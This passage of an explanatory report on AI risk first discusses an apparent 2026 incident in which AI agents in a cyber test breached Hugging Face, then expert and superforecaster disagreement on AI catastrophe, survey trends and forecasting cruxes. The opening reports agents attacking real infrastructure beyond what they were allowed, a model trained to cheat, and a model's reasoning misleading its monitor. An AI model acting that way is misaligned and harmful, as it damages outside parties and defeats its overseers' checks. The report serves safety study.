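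The Hugging Face attack may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during the same cyber test more than a hundredfold. In a simplified copy of the attack, none of Anthropic's commercial models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, while a model that the company had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. These results suggest that the danger depends heavily on training and safeguards, but they come from simulations, so they could also be falsely reassuring.

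These cases don't show that false reassurance about AI is more common than false alarm. A break-in at a real company gets a thorough investigation, whereas a fear that comes to nothing may never be reported. Fears about future systems are also hard to refute with evidence from present ones.

False alarms also do damage when they teach people to ignore warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer.

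### Finding out sooner

The simplest remedy is to check the assumption that a test depends on to be safe or informative. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox has no unintended internet access, and to monitor each run as it happens. Prompts should also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access. Such a claim, when false, gave the Claude models a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

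Partners should also confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

Developers can reduce evaluation awareness by making tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) did this for GPT-5.2. On each of three measures, the rate of awareness in simulated use was within 2.6 times the rate in real use, much closer than the rate in traditional tests. Some difference remains, so testers should still report how often a model appeared to recognise the test and how its behaviour differed when it did.

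A model's explanation of its own behaviour needs checking against other evidence. Rerunning the model with altered evidence exposed the error in Anthropic's first account, and running the monitor with and without the model's reasoning showed how easily that reasoning could mislead the monitor. Both checks are a small burden compared with a break-in, and developers could make them routine.

Developers also need rules for acting on a warning before they understand it. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI knew what to look for when it checked. A fairer test would use staged incidents that the people who built the monitors had not seen.

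Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems before the review begins. Anthropic discovered the January incident because, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed some that its own review had missed.

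## The 2022 tournament in which forecasters and experts did not converge

Tests and audits of AI systems do not produce a probability of catastrophe, so anyone who wants an estimate has to ask people for their judgement. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, did this on an unusual scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The organisers paid them to argue with each other and hoped that their estimates would converge.

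Accounts differ on the size of each group. A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table contains forecasts from 88 superforecasters. The post must have swapped the two figures, so 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part.

### How the tournament worked

Every participant estimated the chances of several disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant more than 10% of people dying within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Participants also answered some of 45 shorter-term questions, including ones about AI benchmarks and AI spending.

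In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, and they wrote more than five million words.

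The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours of work a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward its accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each person gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' answers best scored highest. The hope is that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at forecasting events. There is some evidence of this for short-range questions but none yet for distant ones.

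### The final estimates

The table gives the median forecasts for AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

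The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Their estimate for 2030 was 200 times as high, so in relative terms the groups disagreed most about the near future.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that forecasters and experts differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. The comparison looks different when the gaps are measured as ratios.

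| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Experts on that risk | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Any cause (all experts) | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The gap on nuclear extinction is almost as wide as the gap on AI, although only about ten nuclear experts took part. In the organisers' separate survey on biological risk, superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1.8% and of extinction at about 0.01%. Scott Alexander reports in his review on Astral Codex Ten that experts said 8% and superforecasters 4% on a broader question about natural plagues. He points out that the groups gave similar answers wherever there was a clear historical record, and disagreed about things that had never happened before.

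### How little the estimates moved

In the first stage, before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Both groups had lowered their estimates rather than moving towards each other, and the gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points because the experts lowered theirs by more. The experts' figure was 12 times the superforecasters' at first and about 8 times at the end.

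Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash" overall. He put little weight on even the experts' shift, because news during those months might have caused it. Dropout may also have contributed to the shift. According to a commenter on the announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

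The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023, after OpenAI had also released GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their estimates, and most didn't.

### Who was right about the first three years

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with the outcomes of 38 short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress.

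| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each outcome was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But faster AI progress in general would make all four more likely, so the evidence is much weaker than that. It still suggests that the experts had the better picture of where AI was heading.

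Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the average individual did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change.

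The organisers had hoped to use participants' short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run estimates to trust, but they found no significant correlation between the two for any of the risks. Neither the sceptics nor the worried can therefore claim that the most accurate participants shared their view. The test was not powerful, though, with only 38 questions, few of them about AI.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will again look better informed about AI's capabilities, but not necessarily about its dangers.

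### Why rational people should have agreed

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot "agree to disagree" under certain conditions. If they start with the same prior, update it by Bayes' rule on different private evidence, and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors for an event, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

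Suppose, for example, that Anna and Ben both begin with a 10% probability that a hazard is real. Anna sees evidence that is four times as probable if the hazard is real, and her estimate rises to 31%. Ben sees evidence that is four times as probable if it isn't, and his falls to 2.7%. When they exchange estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, because each knows where the other started. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so both return to 10% without having told each other what they saw.

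One announcement usually does not reveal that much. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two such people who keep exchanging revised estimates will still reach agreement after a finite number of rounds, provided the possible evidence is finite.

Participants in the tournament had more information than Anna and Ben, since they exchanged reasons as well as numbers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the failure to converge would be puzzling if participants had been Bayesians methodically working through the evidence. At least one of Aumann's assumptions must therefore have failed: participants had different priors, did not update as Bayes' rule requires, or did not trust each other to be honest and rational.

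### Weighing the explanations

Different priors can explain the result even if everyone reasoned well. Suppose one person starts at 10% and another at 1%, and both then see evidence that is five times as probable if the danger is real. They move to 36% and 4.8%. The first person's odds are 11 times the second's both before and after the evidence. Only overwhelming evidence would bring their probabilities close together.

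The tournament provides some evidence for this. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, which suggests that they had a general view of how fragile the world is. Such a view would affect estimates for unprecedented events much more than estimates for asteroids, where the record of past impacts limits what anyone can reasonably believe.

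A related explanation is that many superforecasters distrusted long theoretical arguments. Joe Carlsmith's well-known argument about AI systems that seek power multiplies four probabilities to estimate the chance that such systems do enormous damage by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

A sceptic who halved each of these would get 0.8%, a sixteenth of Carlsmith's figure. The two might disagree only moderately about each step and still end up further apart than the groups in the tournament. Persuading the sceptic on one step would only double the sceptic's estimate.

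Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, recalled that many of the others thought recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. They also pointed to the internet, which had affected economic growth less than predicted. In the accuracy study, extending the trend generally worked well, but the sceptics were less accurate on the AI benchmarks.

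Doubts about AI progress explain only part of the gap. Among participants who also answered a survey after the tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.225% during the tournament, and experts had put it at 2%. When the survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the superforecasters said 1% and the experts said 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, down from about nine times. Most of the disagreement was about what would follow from very capable AI. For example, experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters put it at 2 or 3%. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments about AI on a popular podcast, likewise found that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions rather than morals.

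Selection probably explains some of the initial gap between the experts and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously. People who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to become experts on the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned. Learning about the risk may make people worry, or worried people may choose to learn about it.

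Selection also worked in the other direction. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and some very worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to participate. Selection can explain why the groups began far apart, but not why four months of argument failed to bring them closer.

Uneven effort might explain the lack of convergence. McCluskey thought the persuasion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and he did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous users, remembered spending 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting the subject. More engagement would surely have improved the debate, but the organisers found that few minds changed even among the most active participants.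 In a smaller follow-up in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had sceptics and worried experts discuss only AI. They came to understand each other's arguments but still barely converged.

The incentives for the distant questions were weak, and better design could have done little to strengthen them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned before the tournament that existential risk is poorly suited to forecasting contests because feedback on accuracy is so slow. Even in 2100 the feedback may be almost useless. The experts gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving AI until then and the superforecasters gave it 99.6%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1.

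Reciprocal scoring does not fill the gap, because it rewards people for predicting what others think. The AI experts who scored in the top fifth on this measure gave a median of only 0.24% for extinction, but there were five of them, so this is weak evidence that the superforecasters were right. Superforecasters also scored higher because they predicted each other well, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years.

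Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues favour the explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they run little risk of embarrassment. They note that participants strongly concerned about AI overestimated how worried others were, and made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. The overestimate suggests biased judgement. The pattern in the forecasts is ambiguous, because someone who expects the danger to come from much more advanced systems would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years. Confirmation bias could equally have kept the superforecasters from changing their forecasts.

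The most likely main reason the forecasters and experts did not converge seems to be that they had different priors and faced no penalty for keeping them. Poor engagement added to the disagreement, but the follow-up suggests that better engagement would not have produced agreement.

### How uncertain an outsider should be

Someone with no reason to prefer either group could weight their estimates equally, which gives a 1.7% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100. In relative terms, that is much closer to the experts' figure than to the superforecasters'. Even someone who thought the superforecasters nine times as likely to be right would arrive at 0.64%. Modest doubt about a low estimate raises the average considerably when the other estimate is much higher.

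But the truth need not lie between the two estimates. Suppose each group were one person, and the two had shared a prior and formed their first estimates of 6% and 0.5% from independent evidence. By Aumann's reasoning, the figure they should have agreed on depends on that prior. If both had started at 1%, they should have settled on 3%. If both had started at 10%, each had seen reassuring evidence, and combining it should have taken them to 0.3%, below either estimate. If both had started at 0.1%, each had seen alarming evidence, and they should have ended at 24%.

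The estimates may also be unstable. When the institute asked members of the public for the probability of extinction from AI, their median answer was 2%. It then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and the median fell to one in 30 million. Some people chose the lowest figure on the list, so the new answers are not necessarily better. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, but the institute had not tried the experiment on them by 2024. Part of the gap between 3% and 0.38% could therefore reflect how people use small probabilities.

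Persistent disagreement is a reason to expect little from more debate of the same kind, though a new type of evidence could still settle the question. Disagreement does not always call for more doubt. Alexander mentions people who deny the moon landings, whose refusal to change their minds should not make anyone else less sure. An outsider therefore has to look at why people disagree. The tournament's participants had thought carefully and had reasonable records on other questions, so their failure to agree deserves more weight. Alexander had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, and after reading the results he lowered it to between 20 and 25%.

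Karger advises running any decision with both groups' figures to see whether the answer changes. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether faster scientific progress is worth the dangers it may bring, and the result depends heavily on whose forecasts he uses. The disagreement matters less for the earlier precaution, which cost 2 against a loss of 100 and so was worthwhile above a 2% chance of disaster. Both groups put the chance of an AI catastrophe above that, though the superforecasters only just did. Both groups also gave AI the largest share when Hadshar's colleagues asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

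## How far apart expert estimates of AI catastrophe have been since 2016

The tournament recorded disagreement about AI in a single year. Finding out whether experts are coming closer together requires asking similar people the same question repeatedly. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has come closest to doing this. It has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024, according to *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts did not publish the results of the latest survey until September 2026.

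### The four surveys

AI Impacts asks survey respondents two questions about catastrophe. In the outcome question, respondents assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In the extinction question, added in 2022, they estimate how likely it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their answers to this question therefore also cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

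| Fieldwork | Authors invited from | Response rate | Question | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 21% | Outcome | 5% | – | – |
| June–August 2022 | 2 conferences | 17% | Outcome | 5% | 14% | 48% answered 10% or more |
| October 2023 | 6 venues | 15% | Outcome | 5% | 9% | 38% answered 10% or more |
| October 2023 | 6 venues | 15% | Extinction | 5% | 16.2% | Standard deviation of 23 points |
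| December 2024 | 6 venues | 10% | Extinction | 10% | 18.3% | 51% answered 10% or more |

The figures for the first two surveys come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and those for the third come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The standard deviation comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares the researchers' answers with those of 241 language models. The results of the fourth survey come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). That survey's 51% figure combines three versions of the extinction question.

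### What a median leaves out

The median is the middle answer, so it can stay the same while the other answers move apart. Suppose five experts answer 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and a few years later they answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 60%. Both times, the median is 5% and two of the five experts answer 10% or more.

The quartiles do reflect the change. A quarter of the answers lie below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper one. In the example, the lower quartile falls from 3% to 1% and the upper quartile rises from 10% to 25%, so the gap between them grows from 7 to 24 percentage points.

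Percentage points can mislead when probabilities are small. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the danger, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes it, but both are a difference of one point. Log-odds correct for this. If *p* is the probability, they are

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The gap between the quartiles grows from 1.3 to 3.5 on the log-odds scale, which means the odds at the upper quartile went from 3.6 times those at the lower quartile to 33 times. But an answer of 0% becomes minus infinity in log-odds, and a quarter of respondents gave that answer to the outcome question in 2022. An analyst has to replace the zeros with some small number, and choosing 0.01% instead of 0.1% moves those respondents another 2.3 units away from everyone else.

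The median did not reflect a change in answers to the outcome question between 2022 and 2023. It stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Either the more worried half of the field became less worried, or the survey reached different people.

The median answer to the extinction question doubled between 2023 and 2024, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from one popular answer to the next even when opinion shifts only slightly. For example, it would double if the share of respondents answering 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%. The rise in the mean is only about twice its standard error, assuming that the answers were as spread out as in 2023 and that half of the respondents again saw the general version of the question.

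### How much the wording matters

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to three versions of the extinction question, which lets readers separate the effect of the wording from real differences of opinion.

| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

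The last version describes one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more probable. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, perhaps because a more specific story is easier to imagine. Adding a few words changed the median as much as the fourth survey did.

The outcome question produced even lower answers, with a mean of 9% in the same survey. This is odd, because the question asks people to assume that very capable machines will exist, which should raise the estimate if anything. Respondents probably gave the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

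Surveys that define catastrophe differently are even harder to compare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged 18 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant at least about 800 million deaths.

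AI researchers can also seem much calmer when surveys ask about their worries instead of probabilities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts surveys, because a person can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

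### Who answers

The response rate for surveys of AI researchers has fallen from 21% to 10% since 2016, which matters if the people who reply differ from those who don't. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024), a commenter objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond and made up 40% of respondents, they would be only about 20% of the field.

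The same calculation for the 2024 survey shows how far the 51% could be from the true figure.

| Response rate of people who would answer 10% or more, relative to the rest | Their true share of the field |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 68% |
| The same | 51% |
| Twice as high | 34% |
| Three times as high | 26% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust her method is. Her team compared response rates across groups of researchers in 2023 and found that most were similar, which is somewhat reassuring. But this comparison can't show whether the people who didn't reply see AI risk differently from those who did, because their opinions are unknown.

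A constant bias would distort the trend less than the level, but a small change in the bias is enough to produce the same trend. Suppose 47% of the field would answer 10% or more in both years. If 10.9% of these people and 9.2% of the others replied in 2024, the first group would make up 51% of respondents, and the median would double without anyone changing their mind.

The choice of whom to invite has a much larger effect. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. The question covered all causes, but most people in this field consider AI the main one. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of people who work on AI risk, also reported estimates that a commenter called notably higher than those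 of AI Impacts. Selection probably explains part of the difference, as with the tournament's experts, so these numbers are not a good guide to what AI researchers in general think.

Self-selection also affects polls of audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (a 2026 paper on a Harvard audience) used nearly the same extinction question as the 2023 survey and found a mean of 50.5% before the event. The paper attributes the gap mainly to who attended, and also to small changes in the question and two years of AI progress between the surveys.

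The AI Impacts sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, filmed interviews with current and former staff of three leading companies. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about half, and that Nanda put it at 10% or more. These interviews cannot fill the gap in the sample, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says that they are not representative.

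Whether the 59 safety specialists look more divided than the researchers in the 2024 survey can depend on the measure. The specialists' quartiles were 14% and 50%, a gap of 36 percentage points. Among the researchers, 26% answered 25% or more, so their upper quartile was about 25% and the gap between their quartiles was at most about 25 points, smaller than the specialists' gap. But if the researchers' lower quartile was 1%, the odds at their upper quartile were 33 times those at the lower, compared with about six times for the specialists, which would make the researchers more divided. The specialists agree that the danger is substantial and differ over whether it is more likely than not, while the researchers include many people who think there is hardly any danger.

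### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and other experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026 it asked them about catastrophe, using the tournament's definition. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant by then. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

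| Catastrophe caused by AI by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave an unconditional estimate of 12% for 2100, which is higher than even the new panel's rapid figure. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the change in membership could easily account for the whole difference. Many of the tournament's experts already had an interest in existential risk, and the new panel is broader.

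We also can't combine the two columns into one overall estimate without knowing how likely rapid progress is. The panel's first report gave a figure of 23% for the rapid scenario, but we can't assume that this is its probability. The institute had asked what share of panellists would later say that this scenario matched events best. An answer of 23% could mean a 23% chance that nearly everyone would choose it, or near certainty that about a quarter would. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out (see the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*).

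For catastrophe, the institute's summary gives only the experts' medians, so it doesn't show whether the superforecasters' are still far lower. It does give both groups' medians for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts' median was 62% and the superforecasters' was 70%, so the superforecasters can hardly think that AI is harmless. In their written explanations, participants disagreed about whether harm would ever reach the scale of a catastrophe. Some expected smaller disasters to bring protective laws first.

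Even complete agreement among experts would leave a lot of uncertainty. Across its questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributed about half of the variance in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to the uncertainty that each expert reported. Removing all the disagreement would therefore halve the variance but reduce the standard deviation by only 29%.

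That finding predates the questions about catastrophe, but we can make a similar calculation for the 2023 extinction question. If *m* is the mean answer, the total variance of a yes-or-no event is *m*(1 − *m*), and the part that comes from disagreement is the variance of the answers:

0.23² / (0.162 × 0.838) ≈ 0.39.

Disagreement therefore made up about 39% of the total uncertainty, and the other 61% was uncertainty in individual researchers' own estimates. A researcher who says 15% is unsure whether a catastrophe will happen, and would still be unsure if colleagues also said 15%.

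### Has the disagreement narrowed?

The spread of expert estimates cannot be compared reliably across the whole period since 2016, and nothing published so far shows a lasting narrowing. The best evidence for a narrowing is the fall in high answers to the outcome question between 2022 and 2023. But AI Impacts also expanded its survey from two conferences to six venues that year, so the fall may reflect the new respondents. Concern rose in the fourth survey, but the change is small enough for a shift in who replied to explain it. None of the three apparent trends (less worry in 2023, more in 2024, less again on the 2026 panel) is clearly real once the wording, sample and response rate are taken into account.

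Researchers have changed their forecasts of AI progress over the same period. In 2016 they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. By 2023 that date had moved to 2047, and in the fourth survey it was 2042. The dates also depend on wording, since researchers in the fourth survey gave 2098 when asked when every occupation could be automated. Between 2016 and 2023, evidence about what AI can do moved the forecast for outperforming people at every task 14 years earlier, but the median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

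The fourth survey also took place more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026, so it cannot show how researchers reacted to them. The Forecasting Research Institute is better placed to find out. If it asks the same panellists the same catastrophe questions again and publishes the quartiles, readers will be able to see for the first time whether individual experts have moved closer together.

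## Which near-term events would change long-run estimates

Asking the same experts again would show whether their estimates had changed, but not what could change them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute investigated this in a follow-up to the tournament. It brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to look for cruxes, which are questions that resolve soon and whose answers would change someone's long-run estimate (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

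The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and in video calls.

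The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or the world's yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, not to anything a sceptic had told them.

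### Measuring how much an event would teach someone

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and hour-long forecasts on four questions. Each participant estimated the chance that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The organisers could then calculate the participant's probability of catastrophe if it didn't, because the two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average to the participant's current estimate.

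The value of information measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. It starts from a measure of the distance between two probabilities:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

with logarithms to base 10. This is the improvement in forecasting score that someone can expect from switching from *q* to *p* if *p* is right. If *u* is the current estimate, *c* the chance of the event, and *u*₁ and *u*₀ the estimates with and without it, then

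value of information = *c* × *D*(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*u*₀, *u*).

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the typical size of the effect with two imaginary participants.

| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Average of the two | 25.0% | 1.0% |
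| Value of information | 0.013 | 0.0023 |
| Value of knowing for certain about the catastrophe | 0.244 | 0.024 |
| Share of that maximum | 5% | 9% |

The weighted averages are correct: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0, and 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0. For about half the people in each group, the best question on the list was at least this informative. So, by people's own estimates, learning whether one well-chosen event happens by 2030 could remove perhaps 5 to 10% of their uncertainty.

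The same averaging limits how much a sceptic can expect their estimate to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance that their estimate will end up above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%.

The value of discrimination measures whether an answer would bring two people closer together. The gap between estimates *a* and *b* is *D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*b*, *a*), and

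value of discrimination = gap now − (*c* × gap if the event happens + (1 − *c*) × gap if it doesn't).

Here *c* is a compromise between the two people's forecasts of the event (the geometric mean of their odds). A positive value means they should expect to disagree less, and a negative value means they should expect to disagree more.

### The best shared crux

The question that most narrowed the gap between the groups' estimates was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective plans for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment.

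Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a typical pair of participants, a sceptic whose estimate was 0.2% and a concerned participant whose estimate was 22.9%. The sceptic gave the finding a 15% chance and the concerned participant gave it 31.5%, which combine to about 22%.

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| If an evaluator finds the abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
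| If none does by the end of 2030 | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

The expected gap afterwards is 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%. (That figure applies the percentage reduction on the logarithmic scale to the original gap. Averaging the last two gaps directly gives 21.7.)

Nearly all of this small gain comes from the concerned person lowering their estimate if nothing is found. The gain also depends on the two disagreeing about how likely the finding is. If both had given it the same chance, each person's estimates would average out to their starting value, and the expected gap would still be 22.7 points. A crux of this kind therefore relies on a disagreement about the next few years, but these two groups disagreed most about later decades.

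The median sceptic would react more strongly than the sceptic in this pair, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. That would bring the groups much closer in relative terms but would hardly change the gap in percentage points.

### The other leading cruxes

The table gives each group's median forecasts for the other leading questions, all of which resolve by 2030. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

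| Event | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
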